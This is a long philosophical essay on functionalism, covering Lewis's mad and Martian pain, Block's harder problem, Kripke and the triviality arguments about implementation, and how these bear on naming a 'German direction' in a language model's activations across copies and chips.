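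Putnam proposed that mental states are computational states. A coin-operated turnstile is a simple system with two computational states. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. Being locked, in this sense, is nothing more than following these rules, so a turnstile with a steel ratchet and one with an electromagnet can be in the same state. On Putnam's proposal, being in pain is a state of this sort in a far more complicated system, with sensory inputs and movements as outputs. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares the mind on this view to software and the body to hardware.

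Philosophers call views of this kind functionalism. Elliott points out in *Of Mice and Madmen* that the early versions matched a creature's whole mental state with its whole physical state. Lewis's version gives pain, belief and desire separate roles, which makes it easier to describe how they affect each other.

Functionalists think being in pain is a role property, like the property Block calls dormitivity. A pill has dormitivity if it has some property or other that causes sleep.

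Functionalists replace the identity that Kripke attacked with the claim that to be in pain is to be in state F, where F stands for a complete description of pain's causes and effects. Nobody has yet written that description. Functionalists can agree with Kripke that pain could occur without C-fibres, since something else could have the same causes and effects.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave less weight to multiple realization. He argued that if humans, Martians and robots think by very different mechanisms, there will be a separate science for each, and "thought" will be only a label they share. There is also no agreed test of when two mechanisms are different enough to count as multiple realization. Block admits that people who agree that two neural properties are distinct can still disagree about whether they are variants of a single property.

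### The nation of China

Kripke's argument can be turned against the new identity too. Levine reports a version that Block gave in an earlier paper, "Troubles with Functionalism". Block imagined a billion people in China who communicate with one another and, by way of satellites, act as an external brain for an artificial body. In the passage that Pautz and Stoljar quote in *Themes in Ned Block’s Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Block supposes that this system could be functionally equivalent to a person for about an hour. If that person would have been in F, the system is in F. The argument then runs as follows:

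1. If being in pain is being in F, it is so necessarily.
2. It seems possible for the whole system to be in F without being in pain.
3. Nobody can explain this appearance away as Kripke did for heat, because there is no difference between pain and the feeling of pain.
4. Being in pain is therefore probably not the same as being in F.

Some functionalists have responded with a weaker claim, that a creature's functional organisation determines whether it is conscious, while its physical makeup determines what its experiences are like. This also helps with another puzzle, about two people who have the same functional organisation, even though the colour of ripe apples looks to one the way the colour of cucumbers looks to the other. Levine objects that these functionalists have again identified a type of experience with a type of physical state, so Kripke's original argument applies to them.

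A bolder functionalist can insist that the system would be in pain, however odd this seems, since Kripke himself taught that something can seem possible and yet be impossible. Levine concedes that nobody can refute this reply, so he does not think Kripke's argument entirely succeeds. But he asks why it still seems odd. Once we know that heat is molecular motion, we can explain why mercury expands in a thermometer, and there is nothing else about heat to explain. If we learn that pain is C-fibre firing, we can explain why a pinprick makes people pull away but not why it hurts. Levine calls this an explanatory gap and finds the same gap between F and pain. He accepts that physics has brute facts, such as the strength of gravity, but thinks it would be strange for a brute fact to appear only in systems as highly organised as brains.

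The explanatory gap also makes it hard to know which state pain is identical to. Levine imagines aliens with hydraulic nervous systems who show every sign of pain when their "D-valves" open. Pain might be C-fibre firing, or it might be the broader state of having either C-fibres firing or D-valves open. He cannot see what evidence would favour one over the other. Functionalists face a similar difficulty, because they must decide how closely an alien's functional organisation has to match ours for the alien to feel pain.

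Lewis would deny that his theory leaves anything out. He considers someone who has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, and who cannot learn what it is like from any amount of science. Lewis thinks this person lacks abilities, such as recognising or imagining the taste, rather than information. He compares her to a device that stores facts about patterns but can recognise a pattern only after exposure to it. If he is right, a complete description of F could seem to omit the feeling of pain simply because reading a description does not give anyone the ability to imagine that feeling.

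### The madman and the Martian

Lewis wanted his theory to allow for two strange kinds of pain. He imagined a madman who feels pain after moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain helps him concentrate on mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to avoid it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who behaves as we do when injured, but who has no C-fibres and instead has small cavities in his feet that inflate.

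Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, explains why it is hard for one theory to account for both cases. The identity theory implies that the Martian is not in pain, because he lacks the brain state that goes with pain in humans. The simplest form of functionalism, which *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) calls "flat-footed", implies that the madman is not in pain, because nothing in him has the usual causes and effects of pain.

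In Lewis's solution, a state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects in the pain role whenever a member is in it. An individual is in pain if they are in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. If C-fibre firing is pain for humans, the madman is in pain whenever his C-fibres fire, whatever effects the firing has. The Martian is in pain when his foot cavities inflate, because that state fills the pain role in other Martians.

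This rule requires some way of choosing the population. Lewis gives four criteria:

- It is the human population, since "pain" is our word.
- The individual belongs to it.
- The individual is not exceptional in it.
- It is a natural kind, such as a species.

For an ordinary human, mankind meets all four criteria. For the madman, it meets three, because he is exceptional among humans. For an ordinary Martian, the Martian species meets every criterion except being human.

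Alward finds a case in which the criteria conflict. Suppose a Martian is mad, so that his inflated foot cavities do not have their usual causes and effects. Lewis wanted to say that he is still in pain when they inflate. The Martian species meets two criteria, because he belongs to it and it is a natural kind. Mankind also meets two, because it is human and a natural kind. So does the group of mad Martians like him, because he belongs to it and is not exceptional in it. If the criteria have equal weight, the three groups tie.

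One could break the tie by giving less weight to being human and to being unexceptional, but Alward thinks these two criteria then conflict. Suppose humans belong to a larger natural group in which C-fibre firing usually does what it does in the madman. To count his state as pain, Lewis has to give more weight to being human than to being unexceptional. But the other robots of a robot's design are not a natural kind, so the robot belongs with them rather than with humans only if being unexceptional counts for more.

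Alward concludes that Lewis's view may be beyond saving. That seems too strong, since Lewis never said the weights must be the same in every case. Elliott notes that Lewis also seems to have accepted that there is sometimes no fact about which population is appropriate. Block attributes to Lewis the view that an alien without a determinate population is not determinately conscious or unconscious. But then the rule may give no answer for a robot, one of the cases where people are least sure how to use the word.

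Another objection is that the rule makes whether you are in pain depend on other people. Elliott imagines four people who are the only ones ever to be in some mental state. The same physical state fills the role in three of them but not in the fourth, Slim. If a scientist on a remote island makes a dozen clones of Slim, the physical state that used to be typical becomes exceptional. The other three would then no longer be in the mental state, although nothing about them had changed. Lewis avoided this result by including people in similar possible situations in the population, which makes it too large for a dozen clones to change what is typical.

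### Elliott's indeterminacy argument

Elliott argues that a very large population creates a new problem. Lewis's rule limits how many individuals can be exceptions but not which ones.

His simplest example has six mice, each with five neurons. Mouse 1 has five type-a neurons, mouse 2 has four type-a neurons and one type-b neuron, and so on down to mouse 6, which has five type-b neurons. Mice with mostly type-a neurons behave one way, and the rest behave another. According to a simple theory of mouse psychology, mental state A typically causes the first behaviour and mental state B the second. The obvious conclusion is that A is the state of having mostly type-a neurons, so mice 1, 2 and 3 are in A.

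Suppose, however, that "few exceptions" means at most one for each mental state. We could then group the brain states of mice 1, 2 and 6 together as group A. Mouse 6 would be the one exception in A, and mouse 3 the one exception in B. We could instead swap mice 2 and 5, or mice 1 and 4. Every mouse is therefore in A on some acceptable grouping and in B on another, so the rule does not determine which state any of them is in.

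The same construction works for people. If Lennie's C-fibres are firing and George's are not, we can define a new physical state that is the same as C-fibre firing except that George counts as being in it and Lennie does not. Two more exceptions among billions of people make no difference to what is typical, so the new state fills the pain role as well as C-fibre firing does. If pain is C-fibre firing, Lennie is in pain, but if pain is the new state, George is. Anyone could take Lennie's or George's place, so Lewis's rule does not settle whether any particular person is in pain.

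Elliott still thinks functionalism is one of the best approaches available, and he considers two repairs. The first is to prefer whichever state has the fewest exceptions. This gives the right result for the mice but not for the madman, who is an exception by definition. We can always define a state that is like C-fibre firing but excludes him, and it will have one fewer exception. Lewis introduced populations so that such a person could be in pain.

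The second repair is to prefer natural states, such as having mostly type-a neurons, to artificial ones. Lewis used a similar preference to rule out bizarre interpretations of people's beliefs, but he did not apply it to physical states. Elliott sees two difficulties. The first is that human brains may not contain one natural state for each role. After an injury, a region that usually handles one sense can come to handle another, and a strong preference for natural states might mean that people with rewired brains do not really see. The second is that it is hard to say objectively what makes one state more natural than another. Combining the two repairs would help with rewired brains but not with defining naturalness. But no neuroscientist would take "C-fibre firing, except in Lennie" seriously, and the rule needs some preference of this sort whether or not anyone can define it.

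### Block's harder problem

Lewis thought that a theory of which states are pain is also a theory of how they feel. Philosophers who disagree think a creature could have a state that fills the pain role and it would still be an open question whether the creature feels anything. Block's example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek*. Block supposes that Data's inner states affect each other and his behaviour in all the ways that common sense recognises in people, but that the underlying mechanisms share nothing relevant with a human brain.

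Many philosophers believe that consciousness is real, that it cannot be defined by what it does, and that it presumably has a physical nature that science could discover. Block argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile when they think about the android Data. His behaviour is a reason to believe that he is conscious, but the discovery that he works differently inside undermines that reason without showing that he is unconscious. Nobody has any idea what evidence would settle the matter. The science of consciousness has to start from humans and similar animals, and we could extend it to Data only if we already knew whether he was conscious. Block calls this the harder problem of consciousness, to distinguish it from the hard problem of why a brain state feels as it does.

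Block argues that similar behaviour need not have similar causes, so Data's behaviour need not come from feelings just because ours does. He compares two computers that do the same calculations, one electronic and one hydraulic. Fluid helps produce the hydraulic machine's results, but it does not follow that there is fluid in the electronic one.

Someone who wants to count Data as conscious could say that pain is either the human brain state or Data's electronic state. Block thinks this could be true but that we could have no good reason to believe it. When water freezes, its molecules form a lattice, but molten glass hardens without forming one. Scientists could have said that freezing is either process, but they chose to treat the two as different because the combined category explains nothing extra.

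Identifying pain with the role common sense gives it would be no easier to justify. Suppose psychologists discover that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. The common-sense role includes saying "ouch" but not this effect, so the identity might help explain why people in pain say "ouch" but would not explain the change in pitch in the same way. Block sees no good reason for the two effects to have different kinds of explanation.

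Laboratory tests have the same problem. In humans, the perceived brightness of a light is proportional to its energy raised to a certain power, and the other senses follow similar laws. If Data's responses did not fit such a law, he might lack conscious experience, or the law might only reflect how human nerves work. Block thinks we cannot tell which until we know whether Data is conscious.

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objects that physical makeup matters more than behaviour. We are confident that a baby and a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease are conscious, though neither behaves much like a healthy adult. But a robot that behaved exactly like a baby would give us little reason to think it conscious. He argues that we should therefore conclude that Data is not conscious. Block agrees that a shared makeup is an important part of our evidence about other people but denies that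 it is all of it. McLaughlin's examples show that a human makeup can be enough evidence when the usual behaviour is missing, but not that a different makeup outweighs behaviour as rich as Data's.

### Papineau on indeterminate concepts

Block thinks there is a fact about whether Data is in pain, even if we cannot discover it. Papineau argues in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* that there is no such fact, because nothing has settled what our concept of pain refers to.

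Suppose scientists find a physical property that people have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. A more abstract structural property, concerning how the parts of the brain affect each other, will then match their reports equally well. Papineau imagines a silicon double of a human being that has the structural property but not the physical one. Asking the double whether it is in pain won't show whether it feels what we feel, because its structure guarantees that it will say yes when someone pricks it.

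The same difficulty could arise among humans. Papineau argues that if pain involved the same computation in men and women but different neurons, women could not take men's reports of pain at face value.

On Papineau's account, a concept such as pain refers to whatever our use of it tracks in humans. The physical property and the structural one always occur together in humans, so our use tracks both, and nothing makes the concept refer to one rather than the other. He borrows an example from Block about an old word for whale oil. When traders brought in a petroleum product that looked the same and had the same uses, there may have been no fact about whether the word applied to it, because nobody had needed to decide whether the word meant a substance or anything with that appearance and use. For Papineau, how the double feels is definite, but nothing determines whether it is similar enough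 to human pain to count as "pain".

Block also discusses the whale-oil example, but he doubts that a decision about words can settle anything about consciousness. If we invent the phrase "oily stuff" for anything that looks and works like whale oil, no question remains. But we could invent "Tuesdayconsciousness" for consciousness on Tuesdays and still ask whether it feels the same as consciousness on Thursdays. Papineau replies that we keep asking such questions only because we naturally think of pain as something beyond its physical and structural properties, a habit he thinks a materialist should resist. Block would say that a materialist can still wonder what Data feels.

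Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau’s Phenomenal Concepts*, discusses José Luis Bermúdez's objection that if pain is identical to a material property, as Papineau believes, "pain" should definitely name some particular property. Mole compares the case to a brewery that moves to a new site. There may be no definite answer to whether the beer from the new site is still Jones's beer, but before the move people could point at a pint and truly say, "This is Jones's beer." The phrase names some property on every acceptable way of making it precise, but not the same property on all of them. Papineau could say the same about "pain".

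The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a different reply, which would remove the indeterminacy altogether. He suggests that a concept refers to whichever property explains the successful predictions people make with it. For instance, we can predict that people will usually remember what they consciously saw and forget what they saw unconsciously. Birch (2022) answers that functions and neurons explain this pattern equally well. Predictions about robots or insects might favour one explanation over the other, but to count those predictions as successful we would already have to assume that consciousness is functional.

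### Three readings of "pain"

The table below applies three readings of "pain" to the cases so far and to a computer program running on two kinds of chip. It rests on the large assumption that the program has a state that fills the pain role, and it doesn't address what counts as a chip running a particular program.

| What "pain" names | A human whose C-fibres fire | A Martian whose foot cavities inflate | One program on two kinds of chip |
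|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The role property | In pain | In pain | In pain on both chips, with the same property on each |
| (b) The human occupant, rigidly | In pain | Not in pain | Not in pain on either chip |
| (c) The occupant for a population | In pain | In pain, but in a different state from the human | In pain on both chips if the population consists of such machines, but not if it is mankind |

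Reading (b) is the simplest to state. *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* notes that we can easily make "pain-in-humans" rigid, but that pain-in-humans is not the same as pain. Anyone who adopts this reading must say that the Martian is not in pain, even though it writhes and begs for help.

Under reading (c), "pain" may name one electrical state on the first chip and a different one on the second if each chip has its own population. If both chips are common and belong to one population, neither electrical state can occupy the role, because each would have too many exceptions. The occupant would have to be a more abstract state that both chips share, just as Lewis's calculators share the state of whichever register the switch selects. For a language model, the activation is an obvious candidate, since two chips can compute almost the same list of numbers with different circuits.

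### The population of a running copy

Lewis did not discuss copies of a language model, but we can apply his rule to them. The company in question has fine-tuned its copy so heavily that the laboratory's vector no longer produces German and a different direction does. Under Lewis's rule, which state in that copy counts as "the German direction" depends on the population we choose.

The company's copy belongs to two populations, and which vector counts as its German direction depends on which population we use. The broader one is every copy that descends from the laboratory's weights. If most of those still use the original vector, the company's copy is like the madman, and its German direction is the laboratory's vector, even though that vector no longer has its usual effect there. The narrower population is only the copies with the company's weights. In that population, the company's copy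 is like the Martian, and its German direction is the new vector. The laboratory introduced the term for the broader population, much as we introduced "pain" for humans, but the company's copy is unexceptional only in the narrower one. Neither population is clearly a natural kind. Alward found the same conflict in the case of the robot.

The choice also affects whether the number of running copies matters. Suppose the laboratory runs ten copies of the original model and the company runs 10,000 of its own. In the broader population, the original vector has far too many exceptions to fill the role. By renting more servers, the company would have changed what "the German direction" names in the laboratory's copies, although nothing inside them had changed. Slim's clones caused the same problem. We could follow Lewis and include copies that might have existed, but fine-tuning can change a model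 in so many ways that it is unclear which possible copies to include. It would be simpler to count each set of weights once, however many servers run it.

Typicality also works differently when the members of a population are nearly identical. People vary a great deal, so exceptions in a human population are often unusual individuals. Copies of a model with the same weights and precision vary much less, so most exceptions will come from unusual inputs. For example, a direction that produces German in ordinary chat might do something else when the model is writing code. Whether it fills the German role "with few exceptions" would then depend on how many of the inputs ask for code. Researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating which weights, precision and range of inputs they mean when they name a direction.

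## Theoretical arguments about which program a machine runs

A name for a computational state applies on a new chip only if that chip runs the same program as the old one. Engineers rarely have reason to doubt that it does, but philosophers have found it hard to explain what makes two chips run the same program. They use the term "implementation" for the relation between a physical device and the abstract program it runs.

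### One circuit, two operations

A logic gate is a small circuit that takes two voltages and produces a third. Suppose a gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. What the gate computes depends on what the voltages stand for.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| low | high | low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
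| high | low | low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| high | high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. An engineer with a perfect record of the gate's voltages could not tell which operation it performs.

According to *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), implementing a gate requires a physical system, a way for it to change over time, and a "representation relation" that links its physical states to abstract ones. If someone encodes the inputs as voltages, lets the circuit run and decodes the output, the result must match that of the abstract operation. The gate in the table passes this test for AND with one code and for OR with the other.

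Examining the rest of the computer does not settle which labels are correct. If we reverse the labels throughout, every AND gate becomes an OR gate and every OR gate an AND gate, while NOT gates stay the same. The whole machine then computes a different but equally orderly function. People settle the labels by using the keys and the screen, which show digits they already know how to read.

### Kripke on multiplication and malfunction

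Kripke found a further difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed on a code. He raised it in a 1984 lecture in Austria, against Putnam's proposal that mental states are computational states. Burgess (2016) explains it in *Kripke on Functionalism*, working from a transcript of the lecture.

Like the two turnstiles, a mechanical adding machine and an electronic one can run the same program. The mechanical one carries a digit by turning a gear, and the electronic one does it by sending a pulse. If you work out in your head that thirteen times fourteen is 182, followers of Putnam would say your brain is running a program for multiplication. Kripke asked what makes it a program for multiplication.

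The obvious answer, that the program gives the product of any two numbers, cannot be right for brains and calculators, because their memory is limited. Kripke spent much of the lecture on the mathematics of such devices, which computer scientists call finite automata. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length, because it can work column by column and has to remember only the carry, but no program on it can give the right product for every pair of numbers, because the amount it has to remember grows with the numbers.

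A functionalist could reply that the brain runs a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Kripke pointed out that a Turing machine is itself an abstract program, which physical devices can run only imperfectly. A real device makes occasional errors and eventually breaks down, so its answers do not match multiplication perfectly, and they match some other functions just as well. Burgess describes one called "nultiplication", which gives the product if both inputs are below N and zero otherwise. Because N is larger than any number that anyone will ever multiply, a calculator that correctly multiplies two numbers also correctly nultiplies them.

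Kripke argues that we can't establish that a calculator multiplies by saying it would give the product of any two numbers under ideal conditions, without malfunctions or breakdowns. Burgess considers this response the most important point in the lecture. A device malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and physics contains no facts about what an object should do. Malfunctioning is therefore relative to a program. If someone entered a number above N and the calculator displayed zero, it would be malfunctioning as a multiplier but working correctly as a nultiplier. We need to know which program a device runs before we can tell which of its outputs are errors, so we can't identify the program by first excluding the errors.

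Kripke also discussed the idea that a device computes the simplest function that roughly fits its answers. He objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that a measure based on human judgement would itself need interpreting. Followers of Lewis have since developed a version that does not depend on human judgement. They hold that some distinctions are natural in themselves, like the planes along which a crystal splits, and that our rough use of "multiply" is enough to pick out the natural function closest to that use. Burgess finds this incredible but does not refute it. Even if it is right, it does not settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, since the two are equally simple and presumably equally natural.

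Kripke expected his argument to work against Lewis's theory of mental states too, but Burgess cannot see how. One reason to share Burgess's doubt is that Lewis's theory depends on what a state typically does in a population, which is a matter of frequency and does not depend on what anything should do.

### Designers and trained networks

People seldom notice this difficulty with calculators because, as Kripke remarked, calculators do not just fall from the sky. A calculator's designer meant it to multiply, so an answer with a zero in the wrong place is a fault. We cannot appeal to a designer's intention in this way for the brain. Burgess observes that even if a god designed it, we would still need a revelation to learn which program it was meant to run.

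A language model is partly like a calculator and partly like a brain. As with a calculator, engineers specify the operations, including which numbers to multiply and add in each layer and the format for storing them. They can check a suspect chip against that specification. The specification usually leaves some freedom, for example in the order of a long sum, so slightly different results can all be correct. Within those limits, the designers' intentions determine what counts as computing an activation on any chip.

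However, no engineer specified what the trained weights would do or intended any particular direction to control the output language. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs were good. Suppose the German direction fails to produce German whenever the model is writing poetry. This could be an error in a mechanism for producing German or the correct operation of a mechanism for producing German outside poetry, and there is no design to consult to decide which.

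*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a similar case. A network receives two pairs of objects and has to report whether they show the same relation, meaning that the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both. A simple algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose a network follows this algorithm except that, for one pair of different objects, it enters the state it normally enters for identical ones, and so gives the wrong answer. On the paper's theory, the network strictly implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception and fits the network perfectly, even though it is natural to conclude that the network misrepresents that pair.

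Geiger and colleagues give two reasons why the simple algorithm might still explain more. First, simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. Second, if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simple algorithm is an ideal that the network is moving towards.

Training could supply such an ideal in place of a designer's intentions, since it penalises wrong answers. But it usually penalises only the final output, which leaves open which intermediate steps are correct. It also covers a finite number of examples, and by Kripke's argument these fit more than one function. In practice, prediction is the better reason for choosing between descriptions. A researcher who expects the German direction to work on new inputs is relying on the simpler description, and she will find out if it fails.

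### The triviality argument

Kripke's argument leaves open which of several related programs a device runs. Putnam, who had by then abandoned his computational theory of mind, and the philosopher John Searle made more extreme arguments. Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

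Their arguments target a simple view of implementation, on which a device runs a program if we can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the two change in step. Suppose a program only alternates between two states, A and B. Over four seconds, a warming stone passes through 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees. We can define A as being at 20.0 or 20.2 degrees, and B as being at 20.1 or 20.3. The stone then goes from A to B to A to B, as the program requires. We could match the stone to a longer program in the same way by using more temperatures.

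For programs with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that they run on every object that has the right inputs and outputs and meets some weak physical conditions. This is still a problem for functionalists, who want to distinguish systems that behave alike but work differently inside, because on this argument there would be no such difference.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a device must also be disposed to behave correctly in situations that never arise. It would have to move from any state, on any input, to the state that the program requires. The stone fails this test because it would have gone from A to A if a cloud had kept it at 20.0 degrees for another second. Rescorla explains in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that this requirement defeats Putnam's argument, but that Chalmers thinks cleverer versions still succeed against programs whose states have no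 parts.

Most real programs have states with many parts, such as the values of different variables. Chalmers therefore also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a different part of the device. Others have required the physical states to be natural ones, which would exclude states such as "being at 20.0 or 20.2 degrees". Chalmers has also considered requiring a single causal mechanism behind each kind of transition. He accepts that every object implements a trivial program with only one state, but this is not a problem as long as most objects do not implement a complex program such as WordStar.

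These conditions exclude the stone and probably the wall, but they do not decide between AND and OR, because the gate meets them under either code. Its high and low voltages are natural states, its inputs and output are on separate wires, and it would respond correctly to any input. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* separates the problem that objects may implement computations too easily from the problem that nothing may determine which computation an object implements. Philosophers often treat these as one problem, but Chalmers's conditions are much better at solving the first.

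Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that a claim about implementation is substantial once the context supplies a particular way of regarding the device as a computer. For example, once engineers have agreed that high means 1, it is a fact that the gate computes AND, and a test could show that a faulty gate does not. This may be enough for a name to apply on a second chip, even one that uses different voltages, provided that people keep the same convention or translate between conventions.

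### Mapping networks to algorithms

Interpretability researchers face a practical version of the triviality argument when they claim to have found an algorithm inside a network. Geiger and colleagues defend the theory that a network implements an algorithm if we can match parts of the network to variables of the algorithm so that changing either has corresponding effects. They report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, researchers found no set of neurons that matched "the first two are the same". The researchers found a match only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same activations along new axes. The theory therefore has to allow some redescription, and someone has to decide how much to allow.

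The theory becomes trivial if it puts no limit on the mappings researchers may use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, they could then match any neural network to any algorithm. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with linear mappings, researchers can find an algorithm that the network does not use.

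Their simplest example is a language model with an extra neuron whose value is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Researchers test an axis halfway between these two directions by running the model on "The man next to the counter" and replacing its position along the axis with the position it would have for "The woman next to the counter". This moves the gender neuron from −1 to 0, but it also moves the model one unit along the verb direction, which can be enough to change "is" to "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose its verbs, although it does not.

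The researchers call such a finding a parasite feature. They found parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using a standard search method with linear mappings.

The German direction could mislead a laboratory in a similar way. A difference of means might combine one component that only registers German in the input with another that changes the output language when someone steers the model along it. The combined direction would separate the two sets of inputs and steer the model, even if the model never uses the first component to choose its language. The phrase "the German direction" would still refer to the vector the laboratory computed, but the laboratory would be wrong to conclude that this vector is what produces German in ordinary use.

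### Rescorla's account

Rescorla holds that a device implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. He thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for a match between a program's structure and a device's.

He illustrates the difference with a parable. An architect asks an engineer to build an elevator controlled by a simple program. The program has four states, one for each combination of floor (first or second) and door position (open or closed). The engineer builds a stationary box. Pressing the "up" button makes a red light go off instead of moving the box to the second floor. The box has the same pattern of causes and effects as the program, so the engineer insists that it implements the program. The architect fires him because her program was about travelling between floors, which the box cannot do.

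Two physically identical machines can even implement different programs. Rescorla imagines that one society uses a machine with ordinary decimal numerals, while another uses an exact duplicate with numerals in base 13. Each machine holds the numerals "115" and "20" and produces "15". In the first society, the machine computes remainders, since dividing 115 by 20 leaves 15. In the second, the duplicate does not, because the numerals stand for 187 and 26, which leave a remainder of 5, while "15" stands for 18.

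Computer chips provide a real example of this. In the number format called float16, the sixteen bits 0011110000000000 stand for 1. In another common format, bfloat16, they stand for 1/128. Two chips could therefore hold the same bits but different activations, or store the same activation as different bits. If a direction is a list of numbers, as researchers usually assume, engineers have to convert the numbers when they move it between formats, because copying the bits would produce a different vector.

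Rescorla accepts that implementation, on this view, depends on how people use a model to describe things, but he denies that this makes it subjective. The words of a recipe have meaning only because of how people use them, but whether a cook has added salt is still an objective matter. A description can also be ambiguous, as when a program refers to a memory location without specifying whether this is a fixed place on the chip or an address whose contents the system can move. Rescorla thinks programmers can stipulate which they mean. The second reading is more useful for a model on a busy server, because the system constantly moves data.

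The account has some drawbacks. Rescorla does not try to define how a model gets its descriptive content, relying instead on common sense and scientific practice. When a model specifies its states only by their roles, he needs conditions like Chalmers's to keep implementation from becoming trivial. His condition on how a device must start its computation also allows for "internal malfunction", a notion that Kripke considered relative to a program. This is harmless when we name a program first and then ask whether a device runs it. But the account would not help someone who finds an unfamiliar device and wants to know which program it runs, and researchers studying trained networks are often in that position.

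### Merging states with the same future

In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma (2026) want to describe a system's organisation without relying on an observer's labels for its states. They first specify an interface, meaning the inputs the system can receive and the outputs that count. They then treat two internal states as one if every finite sequence of further inputs would produce the same outputs from both. They call the resulting structure the system's canonical functional structure.

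Their example is a machine with four internal states that tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s.

| | State a | State b | State c | State d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | even | even | odd | odd |
| Next state if the input is 0 | b | a | d | c |
| Next state if the input is 1 | c | d | a | b |

States a and b both give the output "even". An input of 0 switches the machine between them, and an input of 1 takes them to c and d, which both give "odd". No sequence of inputs can reveal whether the machine started in a or b, so the two merge, and so do c and d. This leaves two states, Even and Odd. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and an input of 1 switches it.

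After states are merged, each input still takes the smaller machine to exactly one next state. States x and y merge if b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every input sequence w, where b(x, w) is the output that follows when the machine starts in state x and receives w. This includes every sequence that begins with a given input, say 1, so the states that x and y move to after a 1 must also give the same output for every later sequence, and therefore merge too.

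Kanai and Ma prove that any two deterministic systems with the same inputs, outputs and complete behaviour have the same canonical structure. The mathematics comes from automata theory, but the proposal that functionalist theories of consciousness should be about this structure is their own. A mechanical and an electronic adding machine would have the same structure if they gave the same answers to all the same inputs. The proposal also avoids the choice between AND and OR, because the gate has a single structure if we describe its inputs and outputs as voltages.

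The structure depends on the interface, as Kanai and Ma acknowledge. Suppose two chips run a language model and compute slightly different probabilities for the next word. The chips may have the same structure if only the most likely word counts as output, but they have different structures if the probabilities count, however small the difference. Kanai and Ma say that applications will need approximate versions, but they leave open how close the match must be.

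Their definition also requires a system's complete behaviour, which nobody can observe. A finite set of tests will not distinguish a multiplier from a nultiplier. Even if we knew everything an ageing calculator would do, its future breakdowns would be part of its structure, so nothing it did would count as an error. We could leave the breakdowns out, but to identify them we would again need to know what the calculator should do.

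The philosophical objection Kanai and Ma discuss most is that an enormous lookup table would have the same structure as a person if it stored a response to every possible history of inputs. A table that paired only current inputs with outputs would not, because it would have no memory. Kanai and Ma say that a functionalist must either accept that the table with stored histories is conscious or name the further property it lacks, though they do not claim that it is conscious.

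A name like "the German direction" doesn't correspond to anything in the canonical structure, because merging removes every internal difference that doesn't affect the output. Two networks can therefore have the same canonical structure even if they use different directions to produce German. We could include changes to the activations among the inputs, but then we would have to decide which activations in one network correspond to which in the other, and trained networks can be rearranged in many ways without changing their outputs.

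### Dedicated hardware

Kanai and Ma ignore hardware differences that do not affect behaviour, but *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (Shiller, 2026) suggests that some of them may matter. Shiller calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that specific pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. Each piece must keep the same job over time, do few other jobs, and work for that system alone.

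A chip built only for Bitcoin mining is a good example because each of its circuits always performs the same step of one calculation. A public service that generates random numbers from atmospheric noise meets only some of the conditions, because its radio receivers always do the same job but serve lotteries, game developers and anyone else who sends a request.

Human brains seem to be enbrained to a fair degree. For example, the visual cortex processes what people see throughout their lives, and damage to it causes lasting vision problems. But the evidence is mixed, since some regions seem to contribute to many functions. Shiller thinks almost no neuroscientist would deny that functions have any lasting connection to particular circuits.

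Language models on ordinary servers are not enbrained. The same processor cores may compute one layer and then another, and they handle requests from many users in quick succession. Different parts of a single reply may even run on different machines. Experimental neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, give each small processor its own memory, so each tends to keep doing the same part of the computation. A network could be enbrained on one chip and not on another, even if both produced the same outputs. Shiller expects to see such chips in robots sooner than in data centres, where sharing hardware saves money.

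Shiller connects this with the triviality argument. Chalmers suggested in 1996 that the easiest way to keep the parts of a program's state independent is to require a separate physical region for each. Enbrained systems come close to meeting this requirement. But Chalmers hesitated to insist on it because it could exclude systems that we ordinarily regard as computing. This is a serious problem, because an ordinary laptop would not be running a spreadsheet if running a program required dedicated hardware.

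Shiller makes a weaker claim, that enbrainment may contribute to a solution. He adds that it may also matter to functionalists who think that whatever occupies a mental role must be something that would exist whether or not it had that role. A dedicated circuit fits this description well. In a data centre, the best candidate is often something more abstract, such as an activation that the system stores in different places at different times. This would not trouble functionalists who require only the right pattern of causes and effects.

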